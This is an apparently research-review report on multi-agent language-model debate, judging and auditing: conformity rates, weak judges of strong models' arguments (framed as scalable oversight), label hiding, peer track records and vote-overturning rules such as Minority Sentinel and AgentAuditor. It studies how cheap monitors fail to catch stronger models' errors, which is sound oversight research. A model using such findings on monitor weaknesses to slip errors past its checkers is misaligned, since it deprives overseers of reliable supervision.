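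Adding more small judges hardly helped. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, barely above Phi-4 alone, because the top judges mostly make the same mistakes. Letting judges debate made them worse, partly because peers talked correct judges out of their answers, as happened in the 35–40% of split cases mentioned earlier. The best debate among different models scored 84.52%, 3.3 points below its strongest member.

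### Finding an error and fixing it

A model can recognize that an answer is wrong without being able to give the right one. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, measured these two abilities separately. They ran debates among three copies of a model and also had single models review their own answers. They counted every changed answer as a "detection", whatever the reason for the change, then checked whether the new answer was right.

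In 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong. How often models changed their answers varied much more. The table shows four of the debates.

| Model and test | Answers changed per round | Changed answers that were wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, graduate-level science | 1.7% | 53% | +5.4 points |
| GPT-4.1, hard competition mathematics | 9.2% | 79% | −1.0 |
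| GPT-4.1, AIME (a harder mathematics contest) | 21.0% | 84% | +8.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, grade-school mathematics | 11.9% | 94% | −9.0 |

Nilayam and colleagues argue that more agents or rounds cannot raise expected accuracy while most changed answers are wrong. The gain on AIME suggests otherwise, though they think voting produced some of it. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy, so the effect depends on whether the changes create more right answers than they remove. They also report that fewer than 2% of the changes replaced a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with Llama's nine-point drop.

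Their agents were copies of one model, so the results do not show how well a cheap model spots a stronger one's errors. They do suggest that a second attempt by the model that made the mistake is a weak recheck. In the example of 150 flags, a recheck that corrects only 20% of the flagged errors must spoil fewer than 13% of the flagged right answers to raise accuracy. A recheck that adds something new, such as a calculator, a document or a more capable model, is more likely to raise accuracy.

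### A small auditor for a large model, and the reverse

Pavlíček and colleagues tested two Qwen 3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, as checks on each other. Their systems assessed 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. For each claim, every system read the same passages, mixed with passages written for other claims.

A single model first judged whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. Then a separate process began:

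1. Two proposers quoted passages as evidence for or against the claim.
2. An auditor read the quotations without knowing which side each was meant to support, and reported what each one established.
3. A program kept a quotation only if the auditor read it the same way as the proposer. It issued a verdict if the remaining quotations allowed one.
4. That verdict replaced the judge's. If there was none, the judge's verdict stood.

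| Judge and proposers | Auditor | Judge alone | After the audit | Errors corrected | Right verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 9B | 186 | 195 | 16 | 7 |
| 9B | 27B | 186 | 197 | 18 | 7 |
| 27B | 27B | 156 | 176 | 28 | 8 |
| 27B | 9B | 156 | 186 | 37 | 7 |

The 27B model was a less accurate judge than the 9B model, mostly because it declined to decide on about half of the claims. In one case, the evidence described two men who had received eight months in prison for throwing bacon at a person. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, but the 27B judge found the evidence insufficient because it did not name the men.

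The 27B model is the weaker model here, so the second row of the table shows it auditing the stronger 9B judge. The audit raised the number of right verdicts from 186 to 197. The 9B model did almost as well when it audited itself, and a majority vote over five of its readings gave 196. The largest gain is in the last row, where the 9B model audited the 27B judge, but this only brought the 27B judge up to what the 9B judge had achieved alone.

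The choice of auditor mattered more than the choice of proposers. Audits by the same model reached the same outcome on 85–95% of the claims even with different proposers, compared with only 72–75% when the proposers stayed the same and the auditor was the other size. Using an auditor from another developer didn't guarantee different mistakes. The 27B Qwen's errors overlapped more with those of Google's Gemma 4 than with those of the 9B Qwen.

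The study replaced the judge's verdicts with the audit's, but its results also show how well audits would flag the judge's errors for a person to check. With the 9B judge and the 27B auditor, the audit reached a different verdict on 35 claims, and the judge was wrong on 28 of them (80%). Flagging these disagreements would catch about a quarter of the judge's 114 errors, along with fewer than 4% of its right verdicts. Replacement gained a net 11 right verdicts, whereas a person who examined the 35 claims could correct up to 28. However, the audit took 176 seconds per claim, compared with 46 for the judge.

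### Weak judges of strong models' arguments

A cheap model could also decide between two strong models that argue for different answers. AI safety researchers have proposed such debates as a way for people or weaker models to supervise more capable systems. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known technologies. One dispute was whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only concerned exploratory research. Each copy defended an assigned answer in three short turns. Judges chose between the two answers before and after reading the debate.

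| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The contrast in the paper's title also partly reflects different starting points. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the people began with a mistaken belief about the topic, which left plenty to correct, while most of the models already had the right answers. Every model in the table except Gemma still finished well above the people.

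Carro and colleagues tested judge models that had been given a mistaken belief in the prompt. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The judges may have been following the instruction to hold the belief, so these figures are weak evidence of how models correct mistakes they make on their own.

Gemma's result matters most for whether a cheap model can check a stronger one. The small model chose well on its own, but it did no better than chance after reading strong arguments for both sides.

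Discussion also led some judges to give up right answers. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it in 17.7%. In panels of different models, the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%. This reversal was statistically significant in panels of seven judges but could be chance in panels of three. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be the cause.

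Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the debate format in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two strong models look for the source of their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer in any of up to five turns. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then gives the final answer. The test used expert-level questions that exactly one of the two strong models initially answered correctly.

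The weak judges scored 19.6% on average without help, 49.2% after a debate with fixed positions, 57.0% after reading two independent arguments, and 62.1% after the collaborative procedure. But always accepting the answer from the better of the two strong models would have scored 64.6%. The collaborative procedure scored higher than that rule for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 (67.6% against 64.9%) but lower for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (56.5% against 64.4%).

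The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little. When the two strong models ended in agreement, it adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the outcome depended almost entirely on which of them had switched. The next table shows how often each one switched in a given turn.

| Model | Switched when it was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
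| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o, the weaker model in its pair on these questions, gave up its position almost every time, whether it was right or wrong. Claude was hardly more selective. It started right 1.8 times as often as GPT-4o, so to avoid losing more right answers than it gained, it had to switch at least 1.8 times as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Its ratio was only 1.1. Kimi's ratio was about 1.8, close to what it needed against GLM. These rates are per turn rather than per discussion, but they fit the final scores. They also show that a weak judge that approves whatever the strong models agree on provides no protection when they agree on a mistake.

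### Before or after reading the reasoning?

Seeing a stronger model's reasoning can help a checker find a mistake, or mislead it into accepting one. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had the same judges assess answers with and without the accompanying reasoning. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small model that got 23% of these factual questions right. The table restates the results as how often the judges flagged answers as wrong.

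| Judge | Errors flagged, answer only | Errors flagged, with reasoning | Right answers flagged, answer only | Right answers flagged, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 8% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 14% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 77% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 9% | 44% |

After seeing the reasoning, the small judges flagged far fewer answers, both right and wrong, while DeepSeek and Claude flagged more of both. Tu and colleagues count this as an improvement for DeepSeek and Claude because their verdicts became more accurate overall, but that gain depends on three quarters of the answers being wrong. If Claude's rates carried over to 1,000 answers of which 900 were right, it would flag 71 of the 100 wrong answers and 85 right ones before reading the reasoning, and 92 wrong answers and 396 right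 ones afterwards.

The test in which DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers comes closest to using a cheap model to check a strong one. In that test, all the judges became more likely to accept wrong answers once they saw the reasoning.

The one advantage of reading the reasoning is that the model flags fewer right answers, which is clearest in mathematics. Qwen3-8B made 30 errors on 500 grade-school problems. When it judged its answers without the reasoning, it flagged 18 of the errors but also 112 right answers. With the reasoning, it flagged just one right answer but only four of the errors.

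Reasoning at length about someone else's solution can also mislead a small model that grades with the answer key. In *SLMJury*, Qwen2.5-3B graded 96.0% of solutions to one mathematics test correctly when it gave a one-word verdict, but 85.5% when it reasoned first. Most of the additional mistakes were on solutions with a plausible argument and a wrong final answer.

The order of the checker's steps matters more than whether it can see the answer it is checking. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B judge wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems. It accepted 71.9% of them when prompted to work out the solution and compare. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted 1.2%, although the answer under review was visible throughout.

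Zhou also proves a limit on such mistakes. A judge that answers independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions. That rate was about 7% in Zhou's test, where the wrong answers came from a model that had to respond without reasoning and was right only about 20% of the time. The limit can be much higher when a cheap model checks a stronger one. In the example with overlapping errors, the weaker model fails on 80 of the 100 questions that the stronger one misses, so it could accept up to 80% of the stronger model's errors.

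Telling the checker to stay independent is no substitute for this order. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied how an earlier score in the prompt affects a judge's own score. In the case where it tested step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning, neither reduced the effect. Pavlíček and colleagues hid the proposers' intentions from their auditor for this reason, but they did not test what happens when the auditor sees them.

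The checker should therefore answer the question itself before it reads the stronger model's reasoning, and the system should record that answer and any flag the checker raises. The checker can then read the reasoning and report again. If there are too many flags to recheck, those the checker repeats in its second report should be rechecked first, since they are more likely to be justified, at least in mathematics. The second report should not cancel a flag, because persuasive reasoning can hide a real mistake.

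This order suits a checker that can solve a fair share of the questions. A checker that can solve hardly any would flag almost every answer, so it is more useful for finding specific mistakes in the reasoning, such as an error in a sum that it can recalculate.

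## Which discussion rules help a correct dissenter hold out and be heard?

For the right answer to survive, a correct dissenter has to keep it and the other agents have to adopt it. Designers can try to encourage both by changing the agents' instructions, what they know about one another, or how much they talk. Many of these rules help a dissenter hold out by making every agent harder to persuade, including the ones the dissenter needs to convince.

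### Holding firm or listening

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested six remedies for conformity on 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model first answered questions alone, then answered again after reading that four other assistants had all given the same answer, without reasons. The four gave a wrong answer if the model had been right, and the right answer if it had been wrong. "Resistance" is how often a model kept its right answer, and "receptivity" is how often it switched from a wrong answer to the right one.

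Without any remedy, resistance averaged 75% on MMLU, 41% on GPQA's science questions and 18% on SimpleQA's factual ones, while receptivity rose from 60% to 70% to 94%. On MMLU, more accurate models were more resistant (a correlation of 0.67) and less receptive (−0.42). A weaker model that is right is therefore more likely to give way than a stronger one would be, and its stronger opponent is less likely to be persuaded.

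The table shows how much each remedy changed the two rates, in percentage points.

| Remedy | MMLU: resistance | MMLU: receptivity | GPQA: resistance | GPQA: receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four peers gives a different, wrong answer (Devil's Advocate) | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| "Focus only on the question" (Question Distillation) | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
| "You are a confident, independent expert" (Empowered Persona) | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
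| "Reconsider the question carefully" (Reflection) | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Change only for a specific reason (Anchored Reconsideration) | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Work through the question step by step first (Reasoning) | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

The first five remedies require an immediate answer, and every one that raised resistance also lowered receptivity. On a graph of the two rates, these remedies and the runs without a remedy lie close to one downward line, which Hussain and Nielbo call a frontier. They wrote the fifth instruction specifically to avoid this trade-off, but it failed to do so. The trade-off varied somewhat between remedies. On MMLU, receptivity fell by 1.1 points for each point of resistance gained with Question Distillation, and by 1.9 points with Reflection. However, each remedy was tested in only one wording, and another wording might have done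 better or worse.

The scripted peers only stated answers, so right and wrong peers looked the same, and an instruction could only raise or lower the model's trust in all of them. The arguments in real debates could help a model be more selective about which peers to trust, but *Not All Flips Are Conformity* found a similar trade-off in debates among five copies of GPT-4o. An intervention that took no account of which answers were right reduced both harmful and helpful adoption of peers' answers, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

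It also matters which model receives the instruction. In the earlier example with overlapping errors, only the weaker model is right on 20 questions and only the stronger one on 220. Suppose both models receive the Reflection instruction and it has the same effects as on MMLU. On the 20 questions, the weaker model keeps its right answer more often (retention rises by 7.9 points) but persuades the stronger model less often (conversion falls by 15.3 points). Across all 240 questions, the stronger model ends with about 14 more right answers than without the instruction, and the weaker one with about 32 fewer.

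Instructing only the weaker model would avoid the fall in conversion. If the stronger model gives the final answer, the weaker model's failure to correct its mistakes does no harm unless those mistakes persuade the stronger model. No study here seems to have tested this.

### When reasoning improves both

Reasoning was the only remedy that raised both resistance and receptivity, and it did so only on some questions. Hussain and Nielbo divided MMLU's 57 subjects into 20 where a model can usually work out the answer, such as physics and accounting, and 37 that mostly require recall. Reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5% in the first group, but changed neither significantly in the second. They chose this division after seeing a similar pattern across the three tests, but a rater unfamiliar with the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

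Their explanation is that a derivation gives the model evidence that does not come from its peers. This helps only if the model can complete the derivation. That would explain why reasoning lowered receptivity on GPQA, where the models averaged only 37% accuracy when answering alone.

Some of the gain in receptivity may come from the reasoning itself rather than from the peers' answers. The models gave their first answers without reasoning, so a model that reasoned the second time could have solved the problem itself, and the study would still have counted this as accepting its peers' answer. A run with reasoning but no peers would separate the two effects. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, where models reasoned before their first answer as well as later ones, reasoning reduced harmful and helpful flips about equally. Current reasoning models may therefore gain less from this remedy.

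Reasoning also uses more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), up to 2,048 for each answer. Hussain and Nielbo recommend that agents work through such problems before seeing their peers' answers, although in their test the agents saw those answers first. They also expect a calculator or a document search to work better than reasoning alone, but have not tested this.

### An assigned dissenter

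Some designers assign one agent to disagree, hoping that breaking the consensus will free others to speak up. The Devil's Advocate remedy does this by replacing one of four agreeing peers with a peer that gives a different, wrong answer. This hardly changed resistance on any of the three tests when the other peers were wrong, and it lowered receptivity by 1 to 4 points when they were right.

A dissenter that gave the right answer was much more useful. With one present, the share of right answers that models gave up for the majority's wrong one fell from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU and from 71.0% to 54.9% on SimpleQA. Soffer and colleagues found no significant benefit on average from one correct ally, but their ally was one of seven peers instead of one of four, and many of their models were smaller. An agent told to disagree usually doesn't have the right answer, so the role alone is of little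 use. A second model that answers independently could support the dissenter if it happens to be right.

Telling a dissenter to sound certain may backfire. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests on MMLU, models adopted the answer of four wrong peers 22.8% of the time when the peers stated it plainly, but 18.6% when the peers said they were "absolutely certain". Adding a vague reason, that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", raised the rate slightly to 24.9%. These styles were tested only with wrong peers, so the results might differ for a peer who is right.

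### Hiding whose answer is whose

In a standard debate, the prompt shows an agent its own previous answer, then its peers' answers, and labels whose answer is whose. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed these labels and showed each agent its own answer and a peer's in random order, as "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2". The change requires no training or extra model calls.

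They measured two rates in cases where an agent and its peer disagreed. Conformity is how often the agent switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is how often it keeps its own. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the agent's beliefs, they extended the urn model behind their earlier theorem about debate. Suppose an agent's urn holds *o* balls for its own answer and *p* for its peer's. After reading both answers, it adds *u* balls for its own and *v* for the peer's, which brings the total to *T*. Then

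conformity − obstinacy = [(*p* − *o*) + (*v* − *u*)] / *T*.

The first difference reflects what the agent already believed, and the second reflects how much weight it gives each source. Suppose the agent starts with six balls for its own answer and four for its peer's. If it adds one for its own and three for the peer's, each answer has seven, and it adopts the peer's answer half the time despite having favoured its own. If it cannot tell which answer is its own and adds two for each, it adopts the peer's answer 43% of the time.

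Identical agents have no reason on average to believe a peer's answer more than their own, so without labels they should switch to the peer's answer about as often as they keep their own, and they mostly did. On professional medicine questions, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements with labels and 51% without. Across five models and four tests, labels favoured the peer in 18 of 20 combinations.

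In one medical case, an agent correctly attributed a baby's persistent diarrhoea after a bowel infection to a temporary lack of the enzyme that digests milk sugar. In the labelled debate, it repeated this conclusion, mentioned the other agent's view, and then switched to fructose intolerance. It kept the right answer in the debate without labels.

Hiding the labels reduced harmful flips more than helpful ones in most cases. For Qwen2.5-32B on medicine, harmful flips fell by 64.3% and helpful ones by 14.9%. Choi and colleagues do not give the underlying rates in their text, but they can be estimated from the switching figures. Assuming one agent was right in nearly every disagreement, harmful flips fell from about 68% to 24% and helpful flips from about 92% to 78%. This is a far better trade-off than any of the instructions produced, though the researchers chose to highlight this example.

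The labels may not be the only cause, because the standard prompt also directs attention to the peers. It asks an agent to consider "these agents' opinions" straight after showing the other agents' answers. In the version without labels, the same phrase also covers the agent's own answer. This may explain why Batra and colleagues found the opposite, that models gave extra weight to a response labelled as their own. Hiding labels also doesn't hide how many peers agree, so in the urn model four peers with the same wrong answer still add four times as many balls as one.

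Hiding the labels would probably help a weaker model keep more of its right answers, but it might make that model less accurate overall. If the estimated rates applied to the 240 questions on which exactly one model is right, the weaker model would keep 76% of its 20 right answers instead of 32%. It would also reject more of the stronger model's right answers, and so end with about 21 fewer right answers in total. The stronger model would end with about 94 more, because it would give up far fewer of its own. Hiding the labels therefore looks most useful when the stronger model makes the final decision.

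These rates come from identical copies of one model, and the method hides only which answer is the agent's own, not which model is more reliable. Choi and colleagues tried to test whether hiding labels makes agents ignore experts. In a team of Qwen2.5-7B agents, they told one to act as a doctor and another to act as a general assistant. When labels were hidden, peers adopted each one's answers a third less often. But both were about 80% accurate, so the "doctor" had no greater expertise for peers to ignore.

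### Judging peers by their record

The opposite approach is to tell agents how reliable their peers are. In Epistemic Context Learning, a method that Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, propose, an agent works in two stages:

1. It reads how its peers answered five earlier questions and summarises how reliable each one is. The history does not include the correct answers, so the agent must judge for itself who was right.
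2. It then reads its summary, the new question and the peers' new answers, and gives its own answer.

The separation stops the new answers from influencing the assessment. When two small models received the history and the new answers together, they largely ignored the history, even after training. The two-stage method requires an extra model call and a longer prompt.

In the main test, one peer was always right and three were always wrong. Zhou and colleagues then reversed the pattern on the final question, so that the peer with the good record was wrong and one with a bad record was right. For an agent that relies on its peers' records, this is like a case where only the weaker model is right. The table shows accuracy in per cent on MMLU-Pro when agents saw their peers' answers but not their reasoning.

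| Agent | No history | History, reliable peer right | History, reliable peer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4 | 96.7 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3 | 92.2 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4 | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for the task | 70.0 | 85.6 | 62.2 |

Gemini gained 12 percentage points when the record pointed to the right answer and lost 38 when it did not, assuming it would have scored 84.4% in both situations without the record. Using the record therefore improves accuracy overall only if the reliable peer is wrong in less than about a quarter of such cases. The threshold is similar for DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini, but about two thirds for Qwen3-4B, which gained more and lost less. These figures are rough because the test had only 90 questions.

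A quarter means that only the stronger model is right in three cases for every one where only the weaker model is. Three of the four model pairs counted earlier exceed that ratio, so track records would often raise accuracy, but the group would lose right answers from the weaker model. The study does not report harmful and helpful flips separately, because the agents did not commit to an answer before reading their peers' answers.

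The benefit was small with more ordinary peers. In one test, the peers were Gemini 3 Flash and three small models, all trying to answer correctly. The two-stage method raised DeepSeek's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 81.1% to 86.7%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 85.6% to 83.3%, a drop of two questions.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may rely too much on peers that were reliable in the past. As a partial remedy, they gave the agent its own independent solution alongside its peers' answers. On 40 GPQA questions where every peer was wrong, this raised Gemini's accuracy from 35% to 55% when it had named the most reliable peer in the first stage. That was still below the 72.5% it scored without any history. They did not test the remedy when a peer with a bad record was right.

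### Working alone instead of talking

A team can also skip the discussion and let each agent revise its own answer before a vote. In the experiment described earlier, ten copies of Qwen did slightly better on arithmetic this way than by debating. Bertalanič and Fortuna also compared the two methods using two other small models and hard MMLU subjects, over three rounds. The table shows the accuracy of both methods and how often debating agents changed right and wrong answers in the last round.

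| Test and model | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, alone | Right answers lost in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Hard MMLU subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| Hard MMLU subjects, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
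| Hard MMLU subjects, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

Working alone was at least as accurate as debate in every row, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens, mostly for reading peers' responses. The worst result was Ministral's on arithmetic. Of 100 questions that its copies solved alone but not in debate, a majority of the debating agents started with the right answer on 56.

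More switches from right answers to wrong ones do not explain every drop in accuracy. On arithmetic, Qwen lost 6.2% of its right answers when working alone, almost as large a share as in debate. A larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen lost no right answers in the last round of debate, yet it scored 58.6% with debate and 63.0% without.

Bertalanič and Fortuna blame conformity, since agents gave their peers' most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. But this figure, for Qwen on the MMLU subjects, probably includes many agents that already agreed with their peers, because on average 87% of them gave their team's most common answer before any discussion.

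Debate also left fewer questions for which any agent had the right answer. On the MMLU subjects, at least one of ten Qwen copies was right at the end for 87.7% of questions when they worked alone and 74.3% when they debated. For Llama, the figures were 89.3% and 69.3%. With four options and ten agents, some of these right answers are lucky guesses, but if even one copy can solve a question reliably, the vote also misses many that are not just luck.

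If agents do talk, fewer rounds may be safer. Wynn and colleagues found an excess of harmful flips that persisted in later rounds. Batra and colleagues ran debates for twelve rounds and found that the agents' answers became less independent, which makes a vote among them less informative. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, the labels' influence grew in the second round.

A model working alone can still abandon a right answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, GPT-4o agents that had initially disagreed on a question changed their answers in 37% of cases without any information from peers. Working alone also prevents a weaker model from persuading a stronger one, so the weaker model's right answer can prevail only if the stronger model reaches it independently or the decision rule selects it.

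## Which decision rules recover a minority answer after the discussion?

If the models still disagree when a discussion ends, a decision rule has to produce a single answer. A majority vote counts each model's answer once and ignores the reasons behind it, so one model with the right answer always loses to two that share a wrong one. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) points out that with only two models, every disagreement is a tie.

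The vote can use the members' answers from before the discussion or after it. Suppose three models work on the problem of the two party venues, where the right answer is 10. If they first answer 10, 10 and 8, an immediate vote gives 10, but a vote after the discussion gives 8 if one of the first two models switches to 8. If they first answer 10, 8 and 8, an immediate vote gives 8, and 10 can win only if the discussion persuades one of the other two models to switch to it.

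Voting on first answers protects right majorities, but it loses every right answer that only one agent gives while the others share the same wrong one. In tests by Choi and colleagues, it was still about three points more accurate than the best version of debate, presumably because right majorities are far more common than right minorities. A vote taken after the discussion counts agents that gave in as full supporters of the majority, so it can overstate agreement, as *Silent Dissent* notes.

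### Learning when to overturn the vote

*Minority Sentinel* uses the record of a debate to predict when the majority is wrong. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered 1,754 questions from six tests independently, then debated them for two rounds. Of these debates, 686 ended in a two-to-one split, and the lone answer was right in 175 of them (26%). Choosing the lone answer in those 175 debates and the majority answer in the rest would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

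Ordinary questions may produce fewer such splits. On GSM8K, the majority vote scored 70.8%, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.2% in tests by Wynn and colleagues. Either the sample was unusually hard or the system misread some answers.

For each split, the method computes 22 features:

- Ten describe the debate, such as how often agents changed position, whether the dissenter held firm, whether each side added new arguments and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning.
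- Four describe the votes, such as the number of different answers at the start and at the end.
- Eight come from GPT-4o, which reads both sides' reasoning without knowing the right answer. It scores each side from 1 to 5 and notes, for example, whether the dissenter found an error.

A classifier built from many small decision trees uses these features to estimate the probability that the dissenter is right. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the system adopts the dissenter's answer. The researchers trained the classifier on four fifths of the splits and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different groups until they had tested every split.

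| Rule | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt the lone answer | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| A simpler classifier (logistic regression) | 24 | 12 | +0.68 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

Minority Sentinel's classifier recovered 22% of the 175 right minority answers. In the other 511 splits, the paper counts the majority as right. There are 2.9 times as many of these, so a rule improves accuracy only if it overturns the vote more than 2.9 times as often when the dissenter is right. GPT-4o overturned the vote in 40% of the splits with a right dissenter and 18% of the others, a ratio of only 2.2. The classifier's rates were 22% and 1.8%, a ratio of about 13. But on tests with more than two options, both sides may sometimes have been wrong, and overturning the vote would then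 not lose a right answer.

Most of the gain does not depend on GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments. Without the eight features based on that assessment, the classifier still gained 1.43 points, and with only the ten debate features it gained 1.25.

The reported gain is probably too high, however. For each of the six tests, the researchers chose the threshold with the largest gain on the same predictions they used to report the result. The best single threshold for all six tests gained 1.08 points, or about 19 questions instead of 30, and it was also chosen after seeing the results.

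The paper emphasises that the gain was positive on every test and with all 20 random seeds. But the best of 91 thresholds will seldom show a loss, because a very high threshold reverses almost no answers and so can do little harm. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the chosen threshold produced a single reversal, which happened to be right. The stronger evidence is that every single threshold from 0.61 to 0.95 gave a gain. The effect is probably real, but closer to one point than two. Choosing the thresholds on the training questions alone would give a cleaner estimate.

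The paper does not report which model gave the 175 right answers, so it is also unclear how often the method recovered a right answer from the weaker model. None of the 22 features identifies the dissenter. GPT-4o-mini was the dissenter in six of the nine wrong reversals. It was prompted to be "skeptical of groupthink", so it may have looked principled even when it was wrong.

### Auditing the point of disagreement

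AgentAuditor, a method that Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, propose, examines the arguments where they diverge:

1. A program splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with nearly the same meaning. The result is a tree that forks wherever the agents part ways.
2. At each fork, an auditing model reads the question, the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch.
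3. It picks the better-supported branch, and the system follows that branch to an answer.

In one problem, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8. One agent added the two kinds of slices together before calculating the number of pizzas, and another counted seven people instead of six. The auditor rejected both branches and kept the one that correctly got three pizzas of each kind.

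The auditor can see how many agents support each branch. To stop it from simply following the larger group, Yang and colleagues trained it on forks where they knew the right branch, which had more support in some forks and less in others. The table shows how often each method gave the right answer on GSM8K.

| Method | Majority right | Only a minority right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
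| A model judges the full responses | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| A model solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

AgentAuditor loses the right answer in 2.7% of cases where the majority is right and recovers it in 65.4% of cases where a minority is right. It therefore raises accuracy unless the majority is right at least 24 times as often as a minority is. Averaged over four tests and four ways of running the discussion, it beat the majority vote by about 3.2 percentage points. The gain was smaller for better models. After a standard debate on GSM8K, it was 3.7 points for a small Llama model and 0.4 for Qwen2.5-7B.

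For 83% of the MuSiQue questions that the vote got wrong, no agent had the right answer, so no selection rule can recover them. The trained auditor recovered 65% of the rest. Based on the published percentages, the auditor overturned the vote on about 730 of 2,400 questions. About 190 of these changes replaced a wrong answer with a right one, 80 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 460 replaced one wrong answer with another. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points, even though only a quarter of the changes produced a right answer.

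Without the special training, which requires questions with known answers, the gain on MuSiQue was 2.5 points. The teams also appear to have been copies of one model, so the results do not show how the auditor treats a weaker model that disagrees with stronger ones. The method probably does little when a weaker model is right by luck, because there is no good reasoning for the auditor to find.

### Scoring the whole debate

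*Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) scores every answer given during the debate. Each agent's first answer earns 20 points. In round *k*, an agent that keeps its answer adds 20/(*k* + 1) points to it. An agent that switches takes 25/(*k* + 1) points from its old answer and gives 30/(*k* + 1) to the new one. The answer with the most points wins.

The score can recover a right answer that most agents started with and then abandoned, but not one that only a single agent ever held. After one round, an agent that kept its answer has given it 30 points, while an agent that switched has given 7.5 points to its old answer and 15 to its new one. If three agents start out right and two switch to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins by 45 points to 30, although it would lose the last vote. If only one agent starts out right and the other two hold the same wrong answer throughout, the right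 answer loses by 60 points to 30.

The scoring also treats a switch as evidence for the new answer, but Wynn and colleagues found that agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. To make switches more informative, Cui and colleagues wrote a prompt against conformity. They warned agents that malicious agents may be spreading wrong answers, asked each agent to name specific errors, and told agents not to switch because of majority opinion. The table shows average accuracy after one round.

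| Prompt | Vote on last answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Against conformity | 55.7% | 64.4% |

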